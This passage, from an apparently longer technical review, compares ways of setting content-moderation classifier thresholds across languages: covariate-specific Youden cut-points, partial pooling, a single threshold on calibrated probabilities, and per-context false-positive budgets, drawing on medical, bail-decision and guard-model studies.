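| Normal, three covariates | 1.7, then 0.4 | 15.8, then 15.4 | 3.6, then 1.4 |
| Skewed, three covariates | 9.0, then 3.6 | 25.7, then 21.7 | 10.7, then 4.5 |

Kernel regression did best with normally distributed scores and one covariate, and with skewed scores when there were only 100 cases. The direct method did best in all other simulations, by a wide margin with three covariates and normally distributed scores. Normal regression barely improved with more data because it fits straight lines and the simulated relationships were curved.

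These results probably overstate what the direct method can do, because Xu and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by comparing the estimates with the true cut-points, which an operator wouldn't know. Their method was also worse at estimating how well its own thresholds worked. With three covariates, normal scores and 500 cases, its typical error in J, which ranges from 0 to 1, was about 0.36, compared with 0.27 for kernel regression.

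The method also assumes that prevalence is the same in every context, because it uses one pair of weights throughout. A random sample reproduces any differences in prevalence in the population, so Xu and colleagues seem to be mistaken when they write that the assumption holds under random sampling. They suggest matching the covariates of the diseased and healthy groups in case-control studies, or else estimating the prevalence at each covariate value. A moderation team could do the equivalent of matching by labelling harmful and benign messages in the same ratio in every context.

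In their application to the Pima Indians study of 268 people with diabetes and 500 without, they chose the penalty by cross-validation. They found that the cut-point rose with age, but the assumption of equal prevalence may have affected this result. Diabetes usually becomes more common with age. If it did in this sample, the fixed weights gave misses too much influence among older people and lowered their cut-points, so the true rise was probably steeper than the estimated one.

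### A full distribution for each class

The most flexible method here is the Bayesian model of Inácio de Carvalho and colleagues. It describes the scores in each class as a mixture of up to 20 normal distributions. Each component has a mean that follows its own smooth curve as the context changes, and a variance and weight that stay the same across contexts. Unneeded components get almost no weight. The mixture can take nearly any shape, including one with two peaks, and its shape can change with the context.

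Fitting the model produces a series of random draws. Each draw is a complete guess at both distributions in every context, and guesses that are more plausible given the data are drawn more often. For each draw, the computer searches a grid for the threshold with the largest index at context *x*. With 1,000 draws, this gives 1,000 values of *c*\*(*x*), which together form its posterior distribution. Their average is the estimate, and the range that contains the middle 95% of them measures the uncertainty. This helps an operator see whether the thresholds for two contexts differ by more than the noise.

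Inácio de Carvalho and colleagues tested the mixture model on 100 simulated datasets in each of four scenarios, with 100 or 200 cases per class. Normal regression performed best in the scenario that satisfied its assumptions, but the mixture model was only slightly less efficient there. In the other three, normal regression was unsuitable and didn't improve with more data. Kernel regression also recovered the right curves, but the mixture model had smaller errors for most sample sizes, especially in the cut-point.

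They then applied it to the Cairo blood sugar readings, in which the cut-point rises with age. The single cut-point of 127 mg/dL had a 95% interval from 118 to 142. Normal regression gave similar values for the index at each age but different cut-points, which is expected if the height of the peak is easier to estimate than its position. The mixture model fitted the readings far better than the normal model for people without diabetes and slightly better for people with diabetes, so its cut-points are more believable. They also tried more flexible age curves, which mainly made the estimates less certain.

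### How much the choice of model matters

Ghosal examined this question more systematically, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each setting. Importantly for moderation, the estimated Youden cut-point varied much more when the classes were closer together. With 100 cases per class and normal classes of equal variance, the middle half of the estimates from a normal model spanned 0.10 units when the class means were 2.5 standard deviations apart and 0.65 units when they were 0.2 standard deviations apart. For the threshold nearest the top-left corner of the ROC plot, the span was about 0.11 in both cases.

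In Ghosal's simulation with a covariate, the span also differed between contexts in a single dataset. It was 0.13 where the means were 1.5 apart and 0.28 where they were 0.5 apart. So the Youden cut-point is hardest to estimate in the contexts where the classifier is weakest. If those are also the languages with the fewest labelled messages, the small samples make the estimates even less precise.

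Skewed scores caused large biases. In one simulated context, the true cut-point works out at about 7.7, but the median estimate from normal regression was 5 units too high, partly because the model assumed the same spread in every context. A more flexible model reduced the bias to about 2.6 units, but its estimates varied much more. Ghosal also speaks well of the empirical search, but these simulations are weak evidence for it because its estimates had almost the same spread however well the classes were separated. When unequal variances put the true cut-point at −0.64, the estimates centred near 0.1, the midpoint of the two means. A search over observed scores shouldn't behave this way, so there may be a problem with its implementation in the simulations.

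Ghosal also estimated separate thresholds for men and women from the biomarkers of 682 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's disease. For the protein tau, all three models that could include sex agreed closely. On a standardised scale, normal regression put the cut-point at −0.02 for men (95% interval −0.08 to 0.05) and 0.24 for women (0.18 to 0.30), which is good evidence of a real difference. For amyloid-β42, normal regression gave women a cut-point of −0.03, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.03. The flexible model gave −0.12, with an interval from −10.8 to 10.3, which is too wide to be useful on a scale where most people fall between −2 and 2. An operator who fitted only the normal model would not have seen that the result depended on the choice of model.

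Fitting at least two models to the same labels and comparing their thresholds is therefore worthwhile. Rodríguez-Álvarez and Inácio's R package, ROCnReg, makes this fairly easy. It includes normal regression, Pepe's version, kernel regression and a Bayesian mixture model, and it reports the Youden cut-point for any context, or the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate. It doesn't include Xu and colleagues' direct method. Its kernel regression accepts only one covariate, and it must be continuous, so this model can't adjust for language.

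### When the context is a language

Because age has an order, readings from people aged 49 and 51 help to estimate the cut-point at 50, but languages have no such order. An analyst can still use normal regression by giving each language its own yes-or-no variable, but the fitted means are then just the average scores in each language, and the languages share only the estimates of spread. The Bayesian mixture model shares somewhat more information across languages, because it uses the same components and weights for all of them. The direct method would need a measure of distance between languages, and it isn't obvious what that should be.

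For a language with few labels, the operator seems to face a choice between a noisy threshold of its own and a global one that ignores it. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It takes a weighted average of the language's own estimate and the global value, and the weight depends on how reliable the language's estimate is:

pooled threshold = *w* × (own estimate) + (1 − *w*) × (global value), with *w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

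Here *s* is the standard error of the language's own estimate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true cut-points across languages. If the true cut-points differ a lot or the estimate is precise, *w* is close to 1 and the threshold stays close to the language's own estimate. This formula is a standard result for combining noisy estimates, though none of the medical studies above uses it to estimate a cut-point.

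Suppose the global cut-point is 1.5 and τ is 0.3. A search over 50 harmful and 50 benign Swahili messages gives a cut-point of 2.1. If the scores are as spread out as in context A, the standard error is 0.28. The weight on the Swahili cut-point is then 0.09/(0.09 + 0.078), or 0.53, and the pooled threshold is 1.82.

| Threshold for Swahili | Value | Typical error across such languages |
|---|---|---|
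| Own estimate | 2.10 | 0.28 |
| Global value | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| Partially pooled | 1.82 | 0.20 |

With 800 messages per class, the standard error would be 0.11 and the weight 0.88, so an estimate of 2.1 would move only to 2.03. The formula moves each language's threshold gradually away from the global value as labels accumulate, so the operator doesn't need a rule for deciding which languages are large enough to have their own.

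The operator has to estimate τ. The estimated cut-points vary more than the true ones because they include sampling error, so the operator subtracts the sampling variance from the variance of the estimates. If the estimates for 20 languages have a standard deviation of 0.41 and a typical standard error of 0.28, then τ² is about 0.41² − 0.28², which makes τ about 0.3. This calculation is very unreliable with only four or five languages.

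A language's own estimate becomes better than the global threshold when *s* falls below τ. In the example, a search needs about 40 messages per class to reach that point. If τ were 0.15, it would need about 330, because halving the error takes eight times as many labels. An operator whose classifier already gives similar scores across languages would therefore need many labels before separate thresholds helped, unless a normal model fitted well enough to replace the search.

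A Bayesian analyst can get the same effect by using the global value as a prior. Subtil and Rabilloud, who used vague priors throughout, suggest that informative ones would be particularly useful in samples of moderate size. It may be better to pool the class means than the cut-points, since harmful messages are usually much scarcer than benign ones. If a language has 400 benign and 20 harmful messages, with normal scores and a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, the midpoint of the means has a standard error of 0.115. Labelling another 400 benign messages would lower this only to 0.113, while finding another 20 harmful ones instead would lower it to 0.083. Here the benign mean can be estimated from the language's own messages, so only the harmful mean needs data from other languages.

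Partial pooling lowers the average error across languages, but it can increase the error for an unusual one. Suppose the true cut-point for Swahili is 2.5, more than three standard deviations from the global value. With 50 messages per class, the pooled threshold would average about 2.03. The system would then flag about 30% of benign Swahili messages, compared with 16% at the true cut-point. A team can check for this by labelling a few hundred more benign messages in the language and counting how many the pooled threshold flags.

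## The case for one threshold on a calibrated probability

An operator who uses a single threshold first decides how much worse it is to miss a threat than to flag a joke. From that, the operator works out how probable harm must be before flagging is worthwhile, and applies that probability everywhere. An operator can find a Youden cut-point without making this decision. People who favour a single threshold accept that the same raw score can mean different things in different languages, but they would correct the scores instead of choosing a new threshold for each language.

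Most of the literature on this rule concerns bail decisions and medical screening. The same algebra applies to moderation, but not all of the fairness arguments do.

### From costs to a probability

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. If a message is harmful with probability *p*, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)C_FP and passing it has an expected cost of *p*C_FN. Flagging is at least as good as passing when the first is no larger than the second, which rearranges to

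*p* ≥ *t*, where *t* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, *t* is 1/11, or about 0.091. If the two are equally bad, *t* is 0.5. Only the ratio matters, so the operator doesn't have to put a monetary value on either mistake.

For the 1,000 invented messages, a *t* of 0.091 means flagging every score band in which at least 9.1% of messages are harmful, so the raw threshold is 0.4. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 10, the mistakes at that threshold cost 285 units in total, compared with 345 at a threshold of 0.6 and 410 at 0.2. (The Youden cut-point is also 0.4 here, because at 10% prevalence the index weights a miss nine times as heavily as a false alarm.)

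Correct decisions can have costs too, such as a reviewer's time. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) proves that any set of four costs, one for each combination of decision and truth, reduces to a single number that serves as *t*. The formula above still works if C_FP is the extra cost of flagging a benign message instead of passing it, and C_FN is the extra cost of passing a harmful message instead of flagging it. If flagging sends a message to a reviewer at a cost of 1, and catching a harmful message saves 50, then C_FP is 1, C_FN is 49 and *t* is 2%. If flagging instead deletes the message, and a wrongful deletion is four times as bad as leaving a harmful message up, *t* is 80%.

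### Why the context drops out

The formula for *t* doesn't include the context. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that the optimal threshold is the same in every context when scores are calibrated within each one.

Let *r* be the calibrated probability and *h*ₓ(*r*) its density among all messages in context *x*. Among messages given probability *r*, a share *r* is harmful and a share 1 − *r* is benign. If the operator flags everything at or above some threshold *q*, the average cost per message is

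Lₓ(*q*) = C_FP ∫ from *q* to 1 of (1 − *r*)*h*ₓ(*r*) d*r* + C_FN ∫ from 0 to *q* of *r h*ₓ(*r*) d*r*.

The first integral is the share of messages that are benign but flagged, and the second is the share that are harmful but missed. Differentiating with respect to *q* gives

Lₓ′(*q*) = *h*ₓ(*q*) [C_FN *q* − C_FP (1 − *q*)].

The bracket is negative when *q* is below C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) and positive when it is above, so the cost is lowest at that value. The density *h*ₓ(*q*) only scales the bracket, so prevalence and the spread of scores in a context affect how much a badly placed threshold raises the cost, but not which threshold is best.

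Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) prove in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* that the rule with the lowest expected loss flags content when its true probability of harm, given everything the system can observe, is above a single threshold. This rule has a lower expected loss than any other that uses the same information, including rules with a different threshold for each group.

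### The same rule on two scales

Let *g*ₓ be the function that converts a raw score in context *x* into a probability. If *g*ₓ always rises with the score, then *g*ₓ(*s*) ≥ *t* exactly when *s* ≥ *g*ₓ⁻¹(*t*). One threshold *t* on the probability is therefore the same rule as a separate threshold *g*ₓ⁻¹(*t*) on the raw score in each context, so a system with forty contexts can accurately be described as using either one threshold or forty.

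In the earlier example, scores in context B are one unit higher than in context A for harmful and benign messages alike. With 10% prevalence in both, Bayes' rule gives log-odds of harm of 2*s* − 4.20 in A and 2*s* − 6.20 in B. This table shows the raw thresholds that correspond to a probability of 0.091, including one for B at a lower prevalence.

| Context | Prevalence | Raw threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Youden cut-point |
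|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.95 | 85% | 17% | 1 |
| B | 10% | 1.95 | 85% | 17% | 2 |
| B | 2% | 2.79 | 58% | 4% | 2 |

In the first two rows the rules nearly agree, and calibration fully corrects the shift that made separate cut-points attractive. They disagree in the last row because harm is rarer in B, which makes a given score weaker evidence of harm. The raw threshold therefore rises to 2.79, while the Youden cut-point stays at 2. Per 10,000 messages, the total cost of errors is about 1,190 units at 2.79 and 1,870 at the Youden cut-point. But the higher threshold misses 84 of the 200 harmful messages instead of 32, so an operator who chose the cost ratio carelessly could do a lot of damage.

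Whether an operator uses one threshold or many depends on the scale used for the scores. A more useful test is whether the raw thresholds all correspond to the same probability of harm. Laidlaw and Russell show that if they don't, a decision-maker who minimises expected loss must be weighting mistakes differently in different contexts. An auditor could use this result to work out how much weight an operator implicitly gives to a missed threat in each language.

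Some systems adjust both the scores and the thresholds. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) describes a check for toxicity introduced by machine translation. The check corrects a toxicity classifier's scores with a baseline for each language, measured on professionally written non-toxic sentences. It then applies a threshold for each language pair, set to give a false-positive rate of about 5%, or a global threshold for pairs without data. Baselines from non-toxic text can align benign scores across languages, but converting scores into probabilities also requires harmful examples.

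### Fitting the conversion

Temperature scaling is the simplest common way to fit *g*ₓ. It divides the classifier's log-odds *z* by a number *T*, so the probability becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)). The operator picks the *T* whose probabilities best predict the labels on messages held out from training. A *T* above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%, which helps when a classifier is overconfident. With *T* = 2, 98% becomes 88%.

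Temperature scaling leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, so it changes no decisions for an operator whose threshold is 0.5. It matters a great deal at lower thresholds. With *T* = 2, for example, it raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.091.

Platt scaling can correct a shift like the one between A and B, because it sets the log-odds to *as* + *b* and fits both *a* and *b*. In the example, *a* is 2 in both contexts, and *b* is −4.20 in A and −6.20 in B. Temperature scaling can't correct the shift because it maps log-odds of zero to 50% whatever *T* is.

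Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The operator sorts the labelled messages by score and gives each harmful message a value of 1 and each benign message a value of 0. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the method replaces both with their average, and it keeps merging neighbours this way until the values never fall as the score rises.

The ten Swahili messages from the earlier example have the labels 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 in order of increasing score. Isotonic regression assigns a probability of 0 to scores up to 0.2, 50% to scores from 0.6 to 1.6, and 100% to scores from 1.9. With so few labels, every *t* between 0 and 50% gives the same raw threshold of 0.6, but a larger sample would give finer steps.

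Half of those ten messages are harmful, far more than in real traffic, so the operator multiplies the odds by the ratio of the true odds of harm to the odds in the sample. If the true prevalence is 10%, the middle step falls from 50% to 10%.

### The equal-standard argument

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that a single risk threshold is not only efficient but also fair, because it holds everyone to the same standard. Suppose a platform flags Hindi messages that are 9% likely to be harmful but allows Polish messages that are 15% likely to be harmful. Hindi speakers then have less freedom to post, Polish speakers have less protection from abuse, and the difference in risk doesn't justify either.

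However, a single threshold generally produces unequal error rates. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues analysed 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where judges use risk scores in bail decisions. A single threshold that detained 30% of defendants would have detained 32% of the black defendants who didn't go on to commit a violent crime, but 14% of the white ones. Equalising these rates with race-specific thresholds would have meant releasing some defendants above the single threshold and detaining the same number below it. The researchers estimated that violent crime by released defendants would then have risen by 7%.

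They explain that an error rate averages over everyone in a group, including people whose risk is far from the threshold. If one group has more people at fairly high risk, it will have more false alarms even when the standard is the same. In the table above, when harm is rarer in context B, the false-positive rate is 17% in context A and 4% in context B. People who favour equal false-positive rates consider that gap itself unjust.

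In an expanded version of the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues consider a policy of screening every American adult with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes, which would cover 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans would bring both figures to 75%. But the change would harm people in both groups, because some Asian Americans at fairly high risk would miss a useful test and some white Americans at low risk would have a pointless one.

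This argument works well for diabetes because either mistake harms the same patient. In moderation, a false alarm mostly harms the person who wrote the message, while a miss harms its readers or targets. A threshold that minimises total harm may therefore be bad for a particular writer. Corbett-Davies and Goel extend their argument to cases in which harms and benefits fall mostly within one community. That seems reasonable for speakers of one language, who mostly read each other's posts, but much less so when one group's posts attack another.

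Calibration is also a weak guarantee of quality. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues describe a malicious official who gives every white defendant the group's average risk, 20%. The scores are calibrated, but with a threshold of 30% he detains no white defendants, however dangerous. A classifier that can't read Somali could produce the same result without anyone intending it. If 5% of Somali messages are harmful and the classifier gives them all a probability of 5%, it is perfectly calibrated, and at a threshold of 9.1% it flags nothing. The rule is still defensible, because flagging every message would nearly double the loss from errors and no other threshold would help. But Somali users would have no protection until somebody built a better classifier.

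### Calibrated on average, wrong in each context

The proof requires the classifier to be calibrated within each context, which overall calibration does not guarantee. Suppose that messages with a score of 0.3 come equally from two languages, and that 10% of them are harmful in the first language and 50% in the second. The score matches the average rate of harm, but it is too high for the first language and too low for the second. With a threshold of 0.2, the system flags all of these messages, including those in the first language, which have only a 10% chance of being harmful.

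Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues found that diabetes risk estimates that leave out race are miscalibrated across racial groups. Asian Americans have diabetes more often than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a nominal threshold of 1.5% corresponds to an actual risk of about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients. Overall figures can easily hide this kind of error. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cites a voice-disorder detector whose errors by age and gender didn't show up in global measures of calibration.

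Guard models, which are language models that screen conversations with chatbots, provide more direct evidence for moderation. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine of them and measured the average gap between each model's confidence and its accuracy. In a test with attempts to trick chatbots into harmful replies, one model, WildGuard, had a gap of 9 percentage points on replies from the chatbot Qwen and 37 points on replies from Koala. An operator who switched chatbots could therefore make the guard's probabilities much less reliable without changing the guard. Some of this variation probably reflects small samples and different rates of harmful replies.

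People who favour the single threshold can accept all this and reply that operators should calibrate within each context. Engineers at Meta do this on a large scale with MCGrad, a method that Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) describe. The engineers list features such as a user's age and country, and the method trains decision trees to find combinations of features and scores where the probabilities are too high or too low. It corrects those probabilities and repeats the process, because a correction in one place can cause an error in another. It stops when predictions on held-out data no longer improve.

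In live tests on 27 models, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. This is evidence about production models in general, not harm classifiers in particular. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues later proved bounds on how quickly such corrections converge in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026). Their experiments confirm that early stopping is necessary to avoid overfitting.

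When the context is among the classifier's inputs, ordinary training may already largely calibrate its scores within each context. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on census and health-survey data and found that using accuracy-maximising thresholds for each racial group barely changed the models trained without fairness constraints. They attribute this to ordinary training, which tends to calibrate scores within groups. They didn't test text classifiers, though, and a classifier trained on little Somali text is unlikely to be calibrated in that language.

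### Labels and prevalence

Calibrating within each context requires labels, as choosing separate Youden cut-points does, but the method's defenders can argue that it uses them more efficiently than a direct search for the cut-point. With 50 harmful and 50 benign messages from context A and a known prevalence of 10%, large-sample theory gives a standard error of about 0.11 for the raw threshold from Platt scaling. The standard error for the Youden search was 0.28.

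The comparison slightly favors Platt scaling, because its assumption that the log-odds rise linearly with the score is true in context A. A Youden cut-point from a normal model does just as well there. Platt scaling also becomes less precise as the threshold moves further from the point where the two classes meet. Its standard error is about 0.19 in context B with 2% prevalence.

Unlike the Youden index, calibration also requires the prevalence in each context. A random sample of 1,000 messages at 2% prevalence contains about 20 harmful ones, give or take four or five. That uncertainty alone moves the raw threshold in context B by about 0.11. Estimating prevalence at twice its true value would make the threshold about 0.35 too low.

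An operator does not always need the whole function *g*ₓ. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) found that 100 to 200 labels per language were enough to decide when a news or sentiment classifier should defer to a person, provided the labels came from real traffic. English labels are a poor substitute, since *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) reports that thresholds validated only in English give less reliable decisions in lower-resource languages.

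Calibration methods that need no labels work inconsistently. Liu and colleagues tried contextual calibration, which measures a guard model's bias on a blank input and corrects for it. This reduced the average error on users' prompts for most models, but raised Llama Guard 2's error on chatbots' replies from 23 to 30 percentage points. Fitting a temperature on one dataset and applying it to the others usually helped, but only slightly. For WildGuard, it reduced the average error on prompts from 14.4 to 14.0 points.

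More labels don't help if the labels are wrong. If reviewers mark reclaimed slurs as harmful, a well-calibrated score reproduces their mistake. Corbett-Davies and Goel discuss the same problem with arrest records, which can overstate crime among people the police watch more closely, and they concede that it has no easy solution.

### Costs that differ by context

A single *t* also assumes the same cost ratio everywhere, which is the least plausible of the assumptions. Missing a message that encourages self-harm is probably worse on an app for teenagers than on a forum for accountants. A false alarm may be worse in a language whose speakers have no other place to talk. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that costs can vary between people and cite the legal scholar Aziz Huq's argument that detaining black defendants may be more socially costly, which could justify a different threshold.

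Proponents of a single threshold would respond by putting into the formula how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm in each context. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm on the teenagers' app and ten times as bad elsewhere, the formula gives thresholds of 2% and 9.1%. This gives up the single threshold but keeps the method, and it gives the operator a specific reason for the difference that others can challenge. A gap between two Youden cut-points could instead reflect a shift in scores, a different prevalence or sampling error.

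Limited review capacity can also make the best thresholds differ. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues prove that capping the number of detentions has the same effect as assigning a larger loss to each one, so a single threshold is still best when every case draws on the same capacity. But reviewers who read only Polish can't help with Swahili. If 400 Swahili messages a day have a probability of harm above 9.1% and the Swahili team can review only 200, the team should review the 200 most likely to be harmful, which raises the threshold for Swahili alone.

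## The case for an error budget in each context

Few operators can say how many times worse it is to miss a threat than to flag a joke. They may find it easier to say what share of innocent messages they are willing to flag, such as one in a hundred. An error budget fixes that share in advance, and each context gets the threshold that meets it. The operator doesn't need to know the relative harm of the two errors or the prevalence of harmful messages. Sex-specific troponin limits, used in diagnosing heart attacks, already work this way.

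### Setting the threshold from benign scores

For a false-positive budget α, the threshold in context *x* is

*c*(*x*) = F₀⁻¹(1 − α | *x*),

which is the score that a share α of the context's benign messages reach or exceed. With 1,000 benign Swahili messages and a 1% budget, the operator sorts the scores and puts the threshold at the tenth highest.

The system then flags exactly ten of these 1,000 messages, but its flagging rate on future messages will differ a little, because another sample would have had a different tenth-highest score. If the scores are continuous and future messages resemble the sample, the true rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 991, whatever the distribution of the scores. Its mean is 1% and its standard deviation is 0.31 percentage points.

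| Benign messages | Threshold | 95% range for the true false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd-highest score | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100th-highest score | 0.8% to 1.2% |

If 1% is a hard ceiling, the operator can use the fifth-highest of the 1,000 scores instead. This gives a 97% chance that the true rate is below 1%, but the system misses more harmful messages.

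Setting the threshold can require very few labels. In a random sample of traffic, only the messages at or above the threshold affect where it falls, so reviewers can start at the highest score and work down until they have found ten benign messages. If 1% of 1,000 messages are harmful and the scores are distributed as in context A, they will read only about 14. Skipping the labels and flagging the top 1% of all traffic would set the threshold too high, because some of the top-scoring messages are harmful. In this example, the false-positive rate would be 0.7% and the system would catch 32% of harmful messages instead of 37%.

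### How much a budget catches

Biostatisticians have a curve for judging this rule. Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, define the AROC, the averaged curve mentioned earlier. For each false-positive rate *t*, it gives the share of all harmful messages that the system catches when every context has its own threshold and a false-positive rate of exactly *t*:

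AROC(*t*) = Σ *w*₁(*x*) ROC(*t* | *x*),

where *w*₁(*x*) is the share of harmful messages that come from context *x*. With a 1% budget, the system catches 37.2% of harmful messages in context A and 9.2% in context C, where the classifier separates the classes poorly. If 70% of harmful messages come from A and 30% from C, the AROC at 1% is 28.8%.

An analyst can estimate the AROC without choosing any thresholds. For each harmful message, the analyst calculates the share of benign messages in the same context that score at least as high. With an error budget of *t*, the classifier catches the message if that share is no larger than *t*. In the earlier sample of ten Swahili messages, two of the five benign messages outscore the lowest-scoring harmful message, one outscores the second-lowest, and none outscore the other three. With a 20% budget, the classifier therefore catches four of the five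 harmful messages. Janes and Pepe point out that this method is equivalent to converting every score to its percentile among the context's benign messages and then using one threshold on the percentiles.

The pooled curve, by contrast, uses one threshold on the raw scores. Inácio de Carvalho and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2018) explain in *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* that each point on the pooled curve averages the contexts' false-positive rates, weighted by each context's share of the benign messages. An overall rate of 1% can therefore hide large differences between contexts. Contexts A and B illustrate this if each supplies half of the benign messages and half of the harmful ones.

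| Thresholds | False-positive rate in A | False-positive rate in B | Sensitivity in A | Sensitivity in B | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, 3.08 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 14% | 47% | 31% |
| Separate, 2.33 and 3.33 | 1% | 1% | 37% | 37% | 37% |

In *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009) consider the AROC at a chosen false-positive rate more meaningful to clinicians than the area under the curve, because clinicians don't have to pick the sick patient out of a pair. Their example is a study of newborns' hearing with 5,056 test results, 149 of them from impaired ears. With the false-positive rate held at 20% for every age and sex, one test detected 35% of impaired ears and another detected 33%.

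The standard errors of those two figures were about 4 percentage points, roughly what a sample of 149 impaired ears would produce even if the researchers had known the right thresholds exactly. Similarly, a moderation team can set an error budget using only benign messages, but it needs harmful ones to estimate what share of them the classifier catches within that budget.

### Fixing sensitivity instead

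An operator who worries more about misses can fix the sensitivity and accept whatever false-positive rate results. The threshold for a sensitivity of *s* is F₁⁻¹(1 − *s* | *x*), the score that a share *s* of the context's harmful messages reach or exceed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) note in *Covariate-specific evaluation of continuous biomarker* that diagnostic tests usually have to operate at a high sensitivity or a high specificity. They estimate the specificity at a chosen sensitivity for each kind of patient, modelling the effect of covariates only near that sensitivity instead of over the whole distribution of scores.

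A sensitivity of 95% means flagging 36% of benign messages in context A and 74% in context C. That might be acceptable if a flag only adds a helpline number to a chatbot's reply, but not if it deletes the message.

An error budget in each context also requires harmful examples from every context. With 50 examples from one context, an operator aiming for a sensitivity of about 95% might set the threshold at the third-lowest of their scores, but the true sensitivity could easily be between 86% and 99%.

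### Why operators want low false-positive rates

Most traffic is benign, so even a modest false-positive rate produces many false alarms. If a service receives a million benign messages a day with scores like those in context A, the Youden cut-point flags about 159,000 of them, and one set by a 1% false-positive budget flags 10,000.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue that real deployments often need false-positive rates below 1%. They trained a guard model to reason in writing before judging whether a prompt or reply was safe. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it caught 77% of unsafe texts on average but flagged 15% of safe ones. Tightening the threshold to meet a false-positive budget of 5% reduced the share of unsafe texts caught to 46%, and a budget of 1% reduced it to 13.8%. A guard with good accuracy at its default threshold may therefore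 be of little use at the false-positive rate an operator can tolerate.

The operator also has to decide whether the budget applies to each check or to the whole answer. Some guards check a chatbot's answer after every sentence and stop it at the first sentence that looks harmful. If each check has a 1% false-positive rate and the checks are independent, such a guard would interrupt nearly 10% of benign ten-sentence answers. If the budget applies to whole answers, the operator should set the threshold using the highest score from each benign answer.

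This is a practical problem for ResponseGuard, a guard for text and images that Na designed to work this way (*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, 2026). At a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of benign answers. Na chose that threshold to stop harmful answers early, and suggests a stricter one where false alarms matter more.

### When there is no range to tune

An error budget works only if the scores vary enough near the threshold. Na compared ResponseGuard, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, with a guard that reasons first. Of the reasoning guard's scores, 99.8% were at zero or one, which left almost no room to move the threshold. With a 1% false-positive budget, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity.

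Tied scores can cause this. If a guard gives 10% of benign replies a score of exactly one, a threshold of one flags all of them, and no higher threshold flags anything. The operator can meet a 1% budget only by flagging a random tenth of the replies that score one, which catches only a tenth of the harmful replies with that score.

Na tested only one reasoning guard, and it was built on a different model from ResponseGuard, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Chegini and colleagues made a better comparison by running their guards with and without reasoning. With a 1% budget, their trained safety guard caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered directly and 13.8% when it reasoned first. Reasoning made the scores more extreme even when the verdict was wrong. As the model reasoned about one safe prompt, its probability that the prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%.

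An operator with a reasoning guard may be able to combine its scores from runs with and without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues found that this preserved most of the benefits of each mode.

### Are equal false-positive rates fair?

Giving every context the same budget also appeals to people who want innocent users to face the same risk of being flagged. If a system flags 17% of harmless Hindi messages and 4% of harmless Polish ones, someone who posts a harmless joke in Hindi is about four times as likely to have it flagged as someone who posts one in Polish.

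Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in their study of bail decisions, call equal false-positive rates "predictive equality". They prove that the best rule under this constraint flags everything above a certain probability of harm in each group, and that this probability generally differs between groups. The proof relies on a swap. Imagine that, in one language, a system flags ten messages that are each 10% likely to be harmful and passes fifteen that are 40% likely to be. Flagging the fifteen instead of the ten leaves the expected number of false alarms at nine, but raises the expected number of harmful messages caught from one to six. Any rule other than a threshold within each group leaves room for a swap like this. (The theorem lets the costs determine the common rate, whereas a budget fixes it.)

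The drawback of this constraint is that it sets different probability thresholds for different groups or contexts. In the Florida data, 14% of the defendants detained under predictive equality would have been released under a single threshold. In moderation, if prevalence is 10% in context A and 2% in context B, a system with a 1% budget in each flags messages in A only when they are at least 61% likely to be harmful, but flags messages in B when they are at least 22% likely. It would therefore allow some messages in A that are more likely than not to be threats and flag some in B that are probably jokes.

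Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that unequal false-positive rates aren't unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher who grades two sections of a course. In both, 20% of the Bs go to papers that deserved an A. In the first section, 20 papers deserve an A and ten deserve a B, and the teacher gives ten Bs, two of them wrongly. In the second, ten deserve an A and 20 deserve a B, and the teacher gives 20 Bs, four of them wrongly. The false-positive rate, which is the share of papers deserving an A that get a B, is 10% in the first section and 40% in the second.

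A student in the second section who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake, but Long argues that he can't complain about being in that section, because the teacher would have graded his paper by the same standard in the other section. Equalising the rates would mean raising grades in the second section or lowering them in the first, and neither seems fair.

Long accepts that innocent people should all run the same risk of punishment in a lottery among people known to be innocent. But a judge or moderator doesn't know who is innocent and has to act on probabilities, so the requirement of equal risk doesn't carry over.

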